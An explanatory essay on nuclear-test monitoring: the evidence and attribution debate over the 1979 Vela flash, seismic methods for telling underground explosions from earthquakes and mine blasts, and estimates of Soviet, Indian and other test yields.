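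Other instruments also recorded unusual readings. At Syowa, a Japanese base in Antarctica almost due south of the Prince Edward Islands, an aurora brightened within seconds of the flash. A radio sounder on Marion Island showed a drop in the number of electrons overhead that began between 00:45 and 01:00. Stations in South Africa and on Kerguelen detected no such drop. A specialist at the Naval Research Laboratory called the drop remarkable but the data extremely poor. Analysts also examined a burst of electrons recorded by a weather satellite, but its timing did not match the flash closely enough, and they attributed it to natural causes.

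Kashkin, Odintsov and Rubleva (2022), in *Impact of nuclear explosions on the ozone layer of the Earth*, found what they believed was the mark of a shock wave in ozone data that a NASA satellite collected 17 minutes after the flash. They assumed that a test had happened and looked for its effects, so the study is a poor check on whether one occurred.

A one-in-50 coincidence is weaker evidence when analysts have looked in many places. If they check ten unrelated records, each with a one-in-50 chance of showing something suggestive, the chance that at least one will is about 18 percent. For this reason, the ionospheric evidence adds little to the case for a test.

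The sound and the iodine found in sheep deserve more weight because they were detected independently of the satellite, so a faulty bhangmeter could not explain them. But analysts already knew about the flash when they interpreted both. Neither locates the event independently as well as supporters suggest, because the analyses of the echo and the wind path both assume a starting point at the islands.

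The case for a test depends heavily on the secret naval report, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the flash alone makes a test as likely as not. Suppose also that the sound is five times as likely with a test as without one, the iodine is three times as likely with a test, and the absence of debris is three times as likely without one. The odds are then 5 × 3 / 3, or five to one in favour of a test, a probability of 83 percent. If the panel was right that such sounds were common, the factor for the sound might be only 1.2, and the probability would fall to 55 percent.

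### Israel, South Africa or both?

None of this evidence identifies the state responsible. Investigators cannot infer a bomb's design from a trace of iodine, and any state with a ship could have reached the area. In October 1979 Gerard Smith, the State Department's senior official on nuclear proliferation, told Congress that there was as much evidence against Israel as against South Africa, "i.e., none".

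American officials suspected South Africa first. It was the nearest state with a nuclear programme, and it had a uranium enrichment plant and a prepared test site in the Kalahari Desert. On the day of the flash, a State Department official drafted options for responding to a "South African nuclear test" without mentioning Israel. But specialists doubted that South Africa could have built a bomb with such a low yield. John Despres, then the CIA's national intelligence officer for nonproliferation, said in 2019 that South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. The South African historian Anna-Mart van Wyk disagreed about the uranium but accepted that the country had no complete bomb to test, which would mean it could not have carried out a test alone.

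Israel had nuclear bombs by then, and American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that it had already produced a small number. Weiss argues by elimination that the five recognised nuclear powers had no need for a small secret test, and that India, Pakistan and South Africa were not capable of one at that place and time. Israel might have wanted to test a small battlefield weapon, such as an artillery shell. This is a reasonable way to rank suspects only if one already accepts that there was a test.

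Some testimony also supports a test. In February 1980 Dan Raviv of CBS reported that Israel had tested a bomb with South African help. His sources were two Israeli journalists, whose book the censors banned, and a politician, Eliyahu Speiser. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT, apparently hinted at the same thing to Ruina, who passed it on to Washington, where officials dismissed it as speculative. These people may have had inside knowledge or been repeating the same rumour. Cohen and Burr, who favour the test explanation, write that such accounts do not yet meet the standards of historical knowledge.

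The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found nothing about a test. Cohen argues that so few Israelis would have known about it that there may have been nothing to intercept. That is plausible, so the lack of intercepts is not evidence for or against an Israeli test. Israel's official secrecy about its weapons is not evidence either, because it began well before the flash. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026) traces it back about 60 years.

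The case for a joint operation by Israel and South Africa rests on known dealings between the two countries and on the supposed location of the flash. South Africa supplied Israel with natural uranium and received a little tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. In 1977 Israel assured Washington that it had not helped South Africa develop nuclear explosives, but avoided giving a full account of their nuclear relations. President Carter decided not to press the matter. Despres came to think the flash was an Israeli test with South African logistical support.

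Without such help, a test near the Prince Edward Islands would have been risky. The islands had no harbour, the sea was probably rough, and 12 scientists and technicians were living on Marion Island. They might have missed the flash, since it was 3:53 in the morning there and a volcano could have blocked their view. The location comes from the hydrophone signals. If the laboratory misread them, the case for South African involvement rests mainly on motive and opportunity.

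Space.com's *The Vela Incident* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Tyler Drumheller, a retired CIA officer, who wrote in 2006 that his sources had provided "incontrovertible evidence" of a South African test. Drumheller did not identify these sources, and his account conflicts with that of Despres, who thought the bomb was Israeli.

### An official split

A month after the flash, American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that a small nuclear explosion had occurred in the atmosphere. By January 1980 a White House memorandum gave the CIA's estimate as "90% plus". The Ruina panel's verdict that May changed few minds in the agencies, and in June the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a rebuttal, which is still secret.

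Jack Varona, a senior official there, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". A State Department official recorded the charge in *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980). On the science, Varona complained that the panel had relied on flimsy evidence and had not had the full naval analysis, partly because the laboratory finished its report after the panel had delivered its own. The panel did hear Berman's team in December 1980, before writing its second report.

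On the day of the flash, Carter listed the possibilities in his diary as "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". By 27 February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. The later entry is good evidence of what his advisers were telling him, perhaps based on early results from the Naval Research Laboratory, but it adds nothing to the physical evidence. Not all government analysts agreed. Jerry Mullins of the Livermore laboratory told senior intelligence officials that a nuclear explosion was "not proven".

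A finding that Israel had tested a bomb would have caused serious political problems for Carter. Only six months earlier, Israel and Egypt had signed the peace treaty he negotiated. Israel had ratified the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, and a 1977 American law required the president either to cut off military aid to any country that exploded a nuclear device or to waive the penalty openly. Blaming South Africa would have increased pressure for sanctions and complicated talks on the future of Rhodesia and Namibia. After the panel reached its tentative conclusions in January 1980, the State Department decided to resume nuclear negotiations with South Africa.

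Concluding that no test had occurred also carried risks. Smith warned that failing to respond could make it harder to restrain Pakistan and India, and other officials worried about accusations of a cover-up.

Weiss and others think these pressures influenced the panel's conclusion. Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, called the idea of political pressure on such scientists "laughable". Despres argued that nobody needed to apply any, because the administration would have required very strong proof before acting and the evidence fell short of it, which was convenient. A convenient conclusion can still be correct, so the panel's argument about the two bhangmeters has to be judged on its merits.

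### Records still to be released

Historians have learned a great deal from the archives since 2006, when the National Security Archive published its first collection on the flash. Smith's files followed in 2016, and released laboratory studies now include Los Alamos National Laboratory's *22 September 1979 Event Report Draft* (1979). But in September 2026, Space.com reported that censors were still withholding much of what the documents might reveal about who was responsible.

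The Naval Research Laboratory's report is the most important missing record. By 2020 the Navy appeared to have found it and had begun a declassification review. The original recordings would show whether a direct signal reached Ascension at 02:06 and how often similar sounds occurred. The panel's second report would show how its members answered the laboratory and whether both groups had examined the same signals. The Defense Intelligence Agency's rebuttal, the Air Force's flight records and two files in Carter's presidential library could fill other gaps.

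These records might settle whether a bomb exploded, but they are less likely to show whose it was, because the American officials who searched for an intercept or other direct proof say they never found any. The answer is probably in Israeli or South African archives, in the orders and logs of whatever ships were near the islands that night.

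## How are underground explosions told apart from earthquakes, mine blasts and collapses?

Seismologists tell underground explosions from earthquakes by the event's location and depth, the direction the ground first moved, and the relative strength of different seismic waves. These methods work well for large events that many stations record, but are less reliable for small events, which are far more numerous and include mine blasts and collapses.

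### Pushing and slipping

An underground explosion presses almost equally on the whole wall of the cavity it creates, so in the simplest model it sends out only P-waves, equally strong in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock under stress suddenly slide past each other along a fault. This produces P-waves only about 20 percent as strong as the S-waves, according to *Identifying Seismic Events* (1988), a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The P-waves also vary with direction, because each block compresses the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it.

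The part of a fault that slips is usually much larger than the cavity of an explosion with similar P-waves, and the slip lasts longer than the explosion. Larger and slower sources produce longer waves, which helps explain why earthquakes have stronger surface waves. Explosions put more of their energy into rapid vibrations.

Seismologists once expected explosions to produce hardly any Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground from side to side, but in the early 1960s they found that some explosions produced strong ones. The usual explanation is tectonic release, in which the explosion lets stressed rock around it slip, causing a small earthquake. But Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, concluded that seismologists still poorly understood how explosions produce S-waves. The main discriminants, which are measurements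 that differ between explosions and earthquakes, therefore depend more on records of past tests than on theory.

### Location and depth

Analysts can identify many events largely by location. If an event took place under the ocean and hydrophones recorded no explosion, it was almost certainly an earthquake. About two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes were offshore, which left analysts in the 1980s with roughly 183 a year on land of mb 4 or above. Location also helped end a false alarm in September 2004, when news media reported a mushroom cloud in North Korea and linked it to seismic signals. The only seismic event analysts found in the area was more than 100 kilometres from the supposed explosion, and the cloud was probably natural.

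The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were about 2.5 kilometres down, and hardly anyone has drilled below 10 kilometres for any purpose. An event well below that depth must be an earthquake. The best measure of depth is an echo. Some of the P-wave energy travels up from the source, reflects off the earth's surface and follows the direct wave to distant stations. If the source is at depth h and P-waves travel at speed v through the rock above it, an echo that goes almost straight up and down arrives later by about

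delay ≈ 2h / v

If seismic waves travel at 6 kilometres per second, the echo from the surface arrives 6.7 seconds after the direct wave for an earthquake 20 kilometres down. For an explosion one kilometre down, the delay is only a third of a second, so the echo merges with the direct wave.

Analysts often cannot pick out the echo and then have to rely on arrival times. At distant stations, a deep event produces nearly the same arrival times as a shallow one that happened a second or two earlier. The provisional depth rule at the CTBTO's data centre therefore includes a large safety margin, and it ruled out an explosion for only about 15 percent of the events in the centre's reviewed list. Many earthquakes are also too shallow for depth to rule out a test.

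### First motion

An explosion pushes rock outward, so the first P-wave should move the ground upward at every station. An earthquake should move it upward at some stations and downward at others. A clear downward first motion is good evidence against an explosion. Upward first motion at every station is weaker evidence for an explosion, because an earthquake may have moved the ground downward only in directions where there were no stations.

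An earthquake near China's Lop Nur test site on 13 March 2003 had an mb of 4.3, and every first motion recorded at distant stations was upward. It occurred on a reverse fault sloping at about 40 degrees, where one block rides up over another. Such a fault sends compressions steeply downward, and the waves that reach distant stations start out in that direction. Seismologists used surface waves to identify the event as an earthquake. They used 16 stations in the region, most of them outside the CTBTO's network, and estimated a depth of about 6 kilometres.

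Data processing can also give a false first motion. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, some seismologists thought the larger of two shocks had begun with a downward motion, which would suggest an implosion. Bowers and Selby found that the first motion was upward but built up slowly, so noise filters had made it hard to see. The signal also contained the regular pulsing of a gas bubble, which showed that it came from an underwater explosion of about five tons.

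### Body waves against surface waves

Earthquakes usually produce stronger surface waves than explosions of similar body-wave magnitude (mb), so comparing mb with surface-wave magnitude (Ms) helps tell them apart. At the Nevada test site, an explosion and an earthquake had almost equal local magnitudes, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large, according to the National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths*.

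The CTBTO's data centre drew a provisional line between the two groups:

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

An event above the line looks like an earthquake, while one below it could still be an explosion. The magnitudes in this table come from Bowers and Selby.

| Event | mb | Measured Ms | Ms on the line | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian test, 11 May 1998 | 5.0 | 3.32 | 4.05 | Explosion |
| Pakistani test, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.44 | 3.93 | Explosion |
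| Lop Nur earthquake, 13 March 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | Earthquake |
| North Korean test, 9 October 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | Earthquake |

North Korea's first test falls just on the wrong side of the line, but this result depends on how one measures mb. The American catalogue used in *Discrimination of Seismic Events (2006 to 2020) in North Korea* (Tibi, 2021) gives an mb of 4.3, which would raise the line to 3.18 and put the test on the explosion side. Averaging only the stations that recorded a signal makes a small event look larger, and the lower mb figure corrects for this.

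Below about mb 4.5, an explosion's surface waves are hard to detect except at fairly close stations. Some observations and models also suggest that explosions and earthquakes become more alike at that size, although studies in Nevada have found the opposite. An earthquake can hide the surface waves of even a larger test. This happened on 30 May 1998, when Pakistan carried out a test about half an hour after an earthquake in Afghanistan.

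The Indian test's Rayleigh waves, the surface waves seismologists use to measure Ms, had the opposite polarity from an explosion's at every station that recorded them, apparently because slipping rock (tectonic release) produced larger surface waves than the explosion itself. The test still fell well on the explosion side of the line, but it is unclear why the method works at all if tectonic release can be this strong.

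### P-waves against S-waves

For events too small to produce measurable surface waves, seismologists compare the amplitudes of P-waves and S-waves at stations within about 2,000 kilometres. For the S-wave they often use Lg, a strong wave of mostly shearing motion that travels through the earth's crust, which gives a P/Lg ratio. Explosions usually have higher ratios, particularly above 2 hertz. One proposed reason is that an explosion's S-waves start to weaken at a lower frequency than its P-waves.

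No single value separates explosions from earthquakes everywhere, because the rock along the path weakens the two kinds of wave differently. Seismologists correct for this with records of earlier earthquakes in the same region. Readings can also differ between neighbouring instruments. P-wave amplitudes varied by a factor of up to eight across one array in Norway and by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. Averaging readings from many stations reduces this variation, but only one or two stations may record a small event clearly.

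Automatic processing can also pair waves from different events. One program matched the S-wave from Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 with a P-wave from a nearby earthquake, and so failed to identify the test as an explosion. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* describes the P/S ratio as effective for events of magnitude 4 or above recorded at least 200 kilometres away, but less certain for smaller events recorded closer.

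### Moment tensors

A moment tensor is a set of six independent numbers that describes the forces at the source. Seismologists adjust the numbers until the calculated waves match the recorded ones. The isotropic part of the tensor represents a change in volume, positive for an explosion and negative for a collapse. Slip along a fault doesn't change the volume, and seismologists call its pattern of forces a double couple.

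Levshin, Ritzwoller and colleagues (2000), in *Isotropic and Nonisotropic Components of Earthquakes and Nuclear Explosions*, studied seven Chinese nuclear tests and three earthquakes at Lop Nur. They expressed the balance between explosion and slip as an angle φ:

tan φ = M(explosion) / M(slip)

Here M is the seismic moment, a measure of the strength of each part. The angle is zero for a pure earthquake and 90 degrees for a pure explosion. All three earthquakes had angles of about zero, and most of the tests had angles between 10 and 50 degrees. At 30 degrees, the explosive part is 58 percent as strong as the slip. In five of the seven tests, slipping rock contributed more to the long-period waves than the explosion did.

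For one of the tests, the possible range of angles included zero. The tests were also large explosions (mb 5.8 to 6.5), and a small one would leave fewer clear surface waves to analyse. Levshin and his colleagues recommended finding out how often shallow earthquakes appear to have an explosive part, since three earthquakes were too few to tell.

Depth and the moment tensor showed that an mb 4.8 event near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022 was an earthquake. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, placed it about 25 kilometres north-west of the tunnels where China had carried out tests. The source was 20 to 25 kilometres deep, far below any possible test, and echoes recorded in Alaska agreed with that depth. The waves also resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the area more than those of past tests.

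The moment tensor indicated a reverse fault, with the double couple making up 72 percent of the source. The other 28 percent does not mean that the event was partly an explosion, because hardly any of it was a change in volume, and a complicated fault or an inaccurate model of the rock can produce the rest. This kind of analysis requires clear signals at several stations, which the two much smaller events of June 2020 in western China did not provide.

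### Mine blasts, collapses and chemical explosions

Mines rarely fire a large charge all at once. They usually set off more than a hundred small charges a few metres apart, with short delays between them. This practice, called ripple firing, spreads the blast over a wider area and a longer time, so its seismic waves look more like those of a small earthquake. Regular delays can also leave a pattern in the waves by reinforcing vibrations at a particular frequency, such as 1 / 0.025 = 40 hertz for charges fired every 25 milliseconds. Stations must be fairly close to record such high frequencies, because rock absorbs them quickly. A large ripple-fired blast could also hide the signal of a nuclear explosion below one kiloton.

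Mining can also cause rockbursts, in which rock breaks suddenly into a tunnel, and larger collapses. The Office of Technology Assessment treated rockbursts as small, very shallow earthquakes, but Bowers and Selby report that mine tremors look like explosions on many of the usual measurements. If the signal is clear enough, the direction of the first ground motion can help identify a collapse, because the rock moves inward.

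The seismic record of a single buried chemical explosion looks like that of a nuclear one because both push the surrounding rock in much the same way. Close to the explosion, the pressure crushes and cracks the rock. Ordinary seismic waves form farther out, where the rock springs back instead of breaking, and they depend on how hard and how quickly the explosion pushed the rock. The strength of the waves also appears to grow with yield at a similar rate for both kinds of explosion.

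Size can still provide indirect evidence of whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Single chemical explosions above about half a kiloton are rare, and most are shallow enough to leave a crater. An explosion as large as North Korea's 2017 test (mb 6.3) could hardly have been chemical. This argument does not work for explosions of a few hundred tons or less.

### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

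On 16 August 1997 a seismic event of about mb 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The best-placed station, an array in northern Norway, was down for repairs. The prototype data centre in the United States still automatically located the event in the Kara Sea within about an hour. Later analysis changed the location only slightly. Ringdal and colleagues (1997) put it at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

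American officials still suspected a test. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the *Washington Times* reported their suspicion 12 days after the event. Government spokesmen then said the event had "explosive characteristics". A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, that the event was natural undersea activity. He put its magnitude at 1 to 2, well below what the stations had measured.

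Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, argued that the location should have settled the matter. The water there was about 400 metres deep, and there was no sign of a drilling operation or of an explosion in the sea. They also compared records from Kevo, a station in northern Finland, with those from a Soviet test in 1990. S-waves fall further behind P-waves as they travel, and in 1997 the gap was about eight seconds longer. If the waves travelled at 4.6 and 8 kilometres per second, which are typical speeds just below the crust, the event was farther from Kevo than the 1990 test by

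8 / (1/4.6 − 1/8) ≈ 87 kilometres

This ruled out the test site without any need to compare the strength of the waves.

Richards and Kim gave two further reasons for thinking it was an earthquake. The P/S ratio at Kevo was lower than for past nuclear tests, and a smaller event followed nearby about four hours later. Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, but seismologists would not expect to detect any after a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

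Ringdal (1997), in *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya*, thought the P/S evidence was inconclusive. The 1990 test was about two magnitude units larger than the Kara Sea event. At a large array in southern Norway, the ratio rose steadily with explosion size from mb 3.8 to 6.0, so a small test might also have had a low ratio. The objection was reasonable, but the Norwegian records contained little useful signal above 3 hertz. The Kevo comparison used higher frequencies, and nobody had yet checked whether size had the same effect at those frequencies.

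Ringdal's objection weakened the case for an earthquake much more than it strengthened the case for a test, because the location did not depend on the P/S ratio. The CIA ruled out a nuclear explosion without deciding whether the event was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. The government took more than two months to reach that position, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The location had been available on the first morning, so the delay had more to do with how officials handled the evidence than with the monitoring network. In September the Pentagon had withdrawn permission for the director of the prototype data centre to present its analysis at a research meeting.

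### North Korea, 2006 to 2020

North Korea offers a better chance to test P/S ratios because stations in the region recorded six declared tests and several other kinds of event. Tibi, a seismologist at Sandia National Laboratories, used records from 13 stations. Besides the tests, they covered the collapse of the cavity after the 2017 test, 13 small earthquakes triggered by that test, and two events of mb 3.6 and 3.8 in the south of the country in 2019 and 2020.

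The tests had higher P/Lg ratios than the earthquakes at every frequency from 1 to 15 hertz. Tibi combined two of these ratios in a formula, using the first five tests and five of the triggered earthquakes to set its values. The formula classified all six tests and all 13 triggered earthquakes correctly, and identified the two southern events as earthquakes. The southern events were more than 300 kilometres from the test site, so they helped check whether the formula worked elsewhere in the country.

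The estimated error rate is much less convincing. Tibi calculated a minimum chance of misclassification of 1.8 percent with the better ratio alone, 5.2 percent with the other, and about seven in a trillion with both. If the two ratios varied independently, combining them would reduce the error only to about 0.4 percent. The much smaller figure depends on how closely the ratios vary together, and five examples of each kind are too few to measure that reliably. Tibi also assumed that a test and an earthquake were equally likely beforehand, but earthquakes are far more common in most places.

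The collapse happened eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test and had a magnitude of 4.0. Its ratios fell between those of the tests and the earthquakes, and Tibi could separate it clearly from the tests but not from the earthquakes. The formula has only two categories, neither of them for collapses, so an analyst would have needed the event's timing and location to recognise it as a collapse.

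The triggered earthquakes also show that an event followed by aftershocks is not always natural. Richards and Kim's argument about the Kara Sea holds for a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya, but not for one as large as North Korea's in 2017.

### Machine-learning classifiers

A machine-learning program learns to classify new events from labelled examples. Mine blasts and earthquakes provide plenty of examples. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, compared programs that sort recordings into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise. They used about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, and none of the explosions was nuclear.

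Good recordings of nuclear tests are scarce. Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a neural network to recognise P-waves from nuclear explosions and earthquakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, reports a success rate of over 95 percent on the validation set. But the researchers left out noisy recordings because they made the network perform worse. The result therefore applies mainly to clear signals, which small tests often don't produce.

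Overall accuracy can also mislead when one kind of event is rare. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a training set with 149,326 recordings of earthquakes and 3,523 of nuclear explosions. A program that labeled every recording an earthquake would be right 97.7 percent of the time and miss every explosion. The number of explosions is much smaller than 3,523, because many stations can record the same one.

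Kassa and Dugda (2025), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification*, reported 93.5 percent accuracy in classifying events from the western United States. Their best program correctly identified all 50 nuclear explosions in the test set. However, their data were 460 catalogue entries with columns such as latitude, longitude and depth, not seismic waveforms. Nearly all the American tests in that region took place at one site in Nevada, so the program may have identified explosions by their location, which would not work for a test anywhere else.

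A fairer check is to keep a whole test site out of the training data, as Barama and her colleagues did with North Korea. Even this does not show how a program would handle a test that a state was trying to hide, because most past tests took place at a few known sites and the states responsible made little effort to weaken the seismic signal. A state breaking the treaty secretly might choose different rock or a different depth.

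Missed tests are the most serious problem for routine use of machine learning, because analysts can discard false alarms but may never look at a test that a program has labelled an earthquake. *Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, a poster from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that the laboratory's program was not accurate enough to handle millions of recordings a day. A program that was right 99 percent of the time would still make 10,000 mistakes in every million recordings. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, are trying to improve such programs by adding measurements that seismologists already use, such as the direction of the first motion.

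Another approach is to compare each new event only with known earthquakes and flag any that do not fit. This requires no recordings of nuclear tests, which are scarce. But it would also flag collapses, mine blasts and unusual earthquakes, and analysts would have to examine each separately.

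## Did seismic data support declared yields and hydrogen-bomb claims?

Seismic data supported the Soviet Union's claim that it kept its tests within 150 kilotons after 1976, but only after American analysts accounted for the difference in rock beneath the Soviet and American test sites. The data did not support the yields that India and Pakistan declared in 1998. North Korea's September 2017 test was large enough to have been a hydrogen bomb, but seismic waves carry almost no information about how a bomb works.

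### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the yield of an underground explosion, seismologists fit a line to the body-wave magnitudes (mb) of explosions whose yields they know:

mb = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote values of 4.45 and 0.75 for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, and 3.92 and 0.81 for well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada. For an explosion of mb 5.2, the two sets of constants give very different yields:

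Semipalatinsk: Y = 10^((5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10 kilotons

Nevada: Y = 10^((5.2 − 3.92) / 0.81) ≈ 38 kilotons

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) has slightly different constants, which give yields of about 9 and 35 kilotons.

Most of the difference in a comes from the upper mantle, the layer just below the earth's crust. Beneath Nevada it is hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P-waves' energy. Beneath Semipalatinsk it is cold and solid and transmits them well. Dry, porous rock around the device also absorbs energy as its pores collapse, whereas hard or waterlogged rock passes more of it on as waves. At greater depth, the weight of the rock above keeps the explosion's cavity smaller, which also changes the strength of the waves.

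The slope b is below 1 because larger explosions put more of their energy into vibrations slower than the waves mb measures, which have a period of about one second. This share changes with yield, so one straight line does not fit every yield. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) drew the Nevada line with a bend at about 50 kilotons.

The way engineers fire a charge can affect the measured magnitude even more than the site does. Khalturin and colleagues found that ordinary mine blasts, made up of many small charges, typically register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units lower than a single well-buried charge of the same total size. With the Semipalatinsk constants, a shortfall of 1.5 units makes a 1,000-ton blast look like a 10-ton one.

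Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. If mb is 0.1 too high, the Semipalatinsk formula overestimates the yield by 36 percent. Seismologists reduce random errors by averaging many stations and by combining P-waves with other kinds of wave. If one method is uncertain by a factor F, then n independent methods of the same quality are together uncertain by

F^(1/√n)

so three methods that are each good to a factor of 2 are together good to about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment, which gives this example, points out that averaging does nothing about an error that all the methods share, such as one caused by differences between test sites.

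### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

American officials knew the true yields only of their own explosions and some French ones, so they estimated the yields of Soviet tests from a magnitude-yield line based mainly on Nevada tests. The 150-kiloton limit took effect in March 1976, and over the following years the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk rose from mb 5.8 to 6.2. On the Nevada line, an mb of 6.2 corresponds to more than 600 kilotons.

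To correct for the mantle, analysts subtract a fixed amount, the magnitude bias, from each Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada line. The result depends heavily on the bias they choose. For an explosion of mb 6.2, Evernden and Marsh's formula for large Nevada explosions, log₁₀(Y) = 1.25 × mb − 4.95, gives these yields:

| Bias subtracted | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 355 |
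| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 170 |

Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, according to Evernden and Marsh. The government did not accept it until 1977 and then adopted a value of 0.2, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh blame this low value for the Reagan administration's charge that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Officials raised the correction several times in the decade after 1977, but the administration was still making the charge in March 1987.

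Surface waves provided a good check on the bias because they mostly bypass the hot mantle. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both P-waves and surface waves. With the uncorrected Nevada line, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as high as the surface-wave estimates. Correcting for a bias of 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk removed the disagreement. P-waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and a separate calculation from their arrival times also gave a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

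Another of Evernden and Marsh's arguments is weaker because they assumed, without showing it, that the American and Soviet programmes were alike. They reasoned that designers in both countries needed similar tests, so the two countries' early tests should show a similar spread of yields, as they do if the bias is well above 0.35.

Even with a good correction, some yield estimates remained above the limit. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large tests after 1978. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, combined P-waves with Lg, the strong wave that travels through the crust, and put the five largest at 157 to 170 kilotons. He also found that no single formula suited the whole test area, because P-waves from its north-eastern part were about 0.15 magnitude units weaker than those from the south-west.

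Sykes's constants for the south-western part, 4.48 and 0.79, give 150 kilotons for an mb of 6.2. This is well below the 230 kilotons in the table, although he too used a bias of 0.35. The estimates differ partly because he started from explosions in hard rock or below the water table. Most American tests were in softer rock, which he estimated raises the overall difference between the two countries' sites to between 0.4 and 0.5.

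A few yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit do not prove a violation. If a state tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of the estimates higher. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the best estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could be above the limit, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests came out above it when estimated the same way.

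Sykes could not rule out tests that exceeded the 150-kiloton limit by 10 percent or less. But he calculated a yield of 193 kilotons for a Soviet test in July 1973, before the limit applied, and was confident that it exceeded 150 kilotons. Tests at two or three times the limit would have been obvious.

In a history of the later negotiations, van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties so that testing could continue. The official bias of 0.2 was certainly too small, but that alone does not show why officials chose it.

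### Measuring a Soviet explosion on the spot

The best way to settle the argument was to measure a Soviet explosion at the test site. In 1987, specialists from U.S. and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats resolve the verification dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They arranged for each country to explode a 100- to 150-kiloton device at its own site in 1988 while the other country's scientists measured the yield.

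The Americans used CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the one that holds the device. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits more and more of the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast this happens. Scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The stated uncertainty for explosions above 50 kilotons was a factor of 1.3.

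For the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988, the *New York Times* reported an American on-site measurement of 115 kilotons and a Soviet one of 122. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) obtained 113 kilotons from seismic waves. This was a strong test of the bias correction because the estimate used curves that seismologists had drawn before the explosion. Without a correction, the Nevada line would have given roughly 300 to 400 kilotons.

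One explosion could not calibrate the whole site, but other evidence agreed with its result. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some tests from before 1973. Sykes calculated yields of 154, 138 and 18 kilotons for tests they had put at 165, 140 and 16, and his calibration hardly changed when he left out the Soviet figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the joint experiment with bringing about the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

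### India's declared yields

Foreign scientists have never made such a measurement at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert, so they have to judge which constants apply there. India announced a yield of about 12 kilotons for its first test, in May 1974. Its mb was about 4.9, which corresponds to 4 kilotons with the Semipalatinsk constants and 16 with Nevada's. The official figure therefore cannot be ruled out from the magnitude alone.

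Terry Wallace, an American seismologist, argued that the yield was much lower. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he thought the test's effects on the ground above it indicated a fully contained explosion of about 1 kiloton. The Archive responds that the published formulas for converting seismic signals into yields differ by more than a factor of four.

On 11 May 1998 India fired three devices simultaneously. It declared yields of 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device (a hydrogen bomb), 12 for a fission bomb and 0.2 for a small device, according to Physics Today (1998). Scientists at American weapons laboratories put the total at 15 to 25 kilotons, compared with the declared 55. The Tucson Weekly's *Nuke Duds?* gives Wallace's estimate as 10 to 15 kilotons. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that Brian Barker and colleagues, writing in *Science*,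 also concluded that India had exaggerated the yields.
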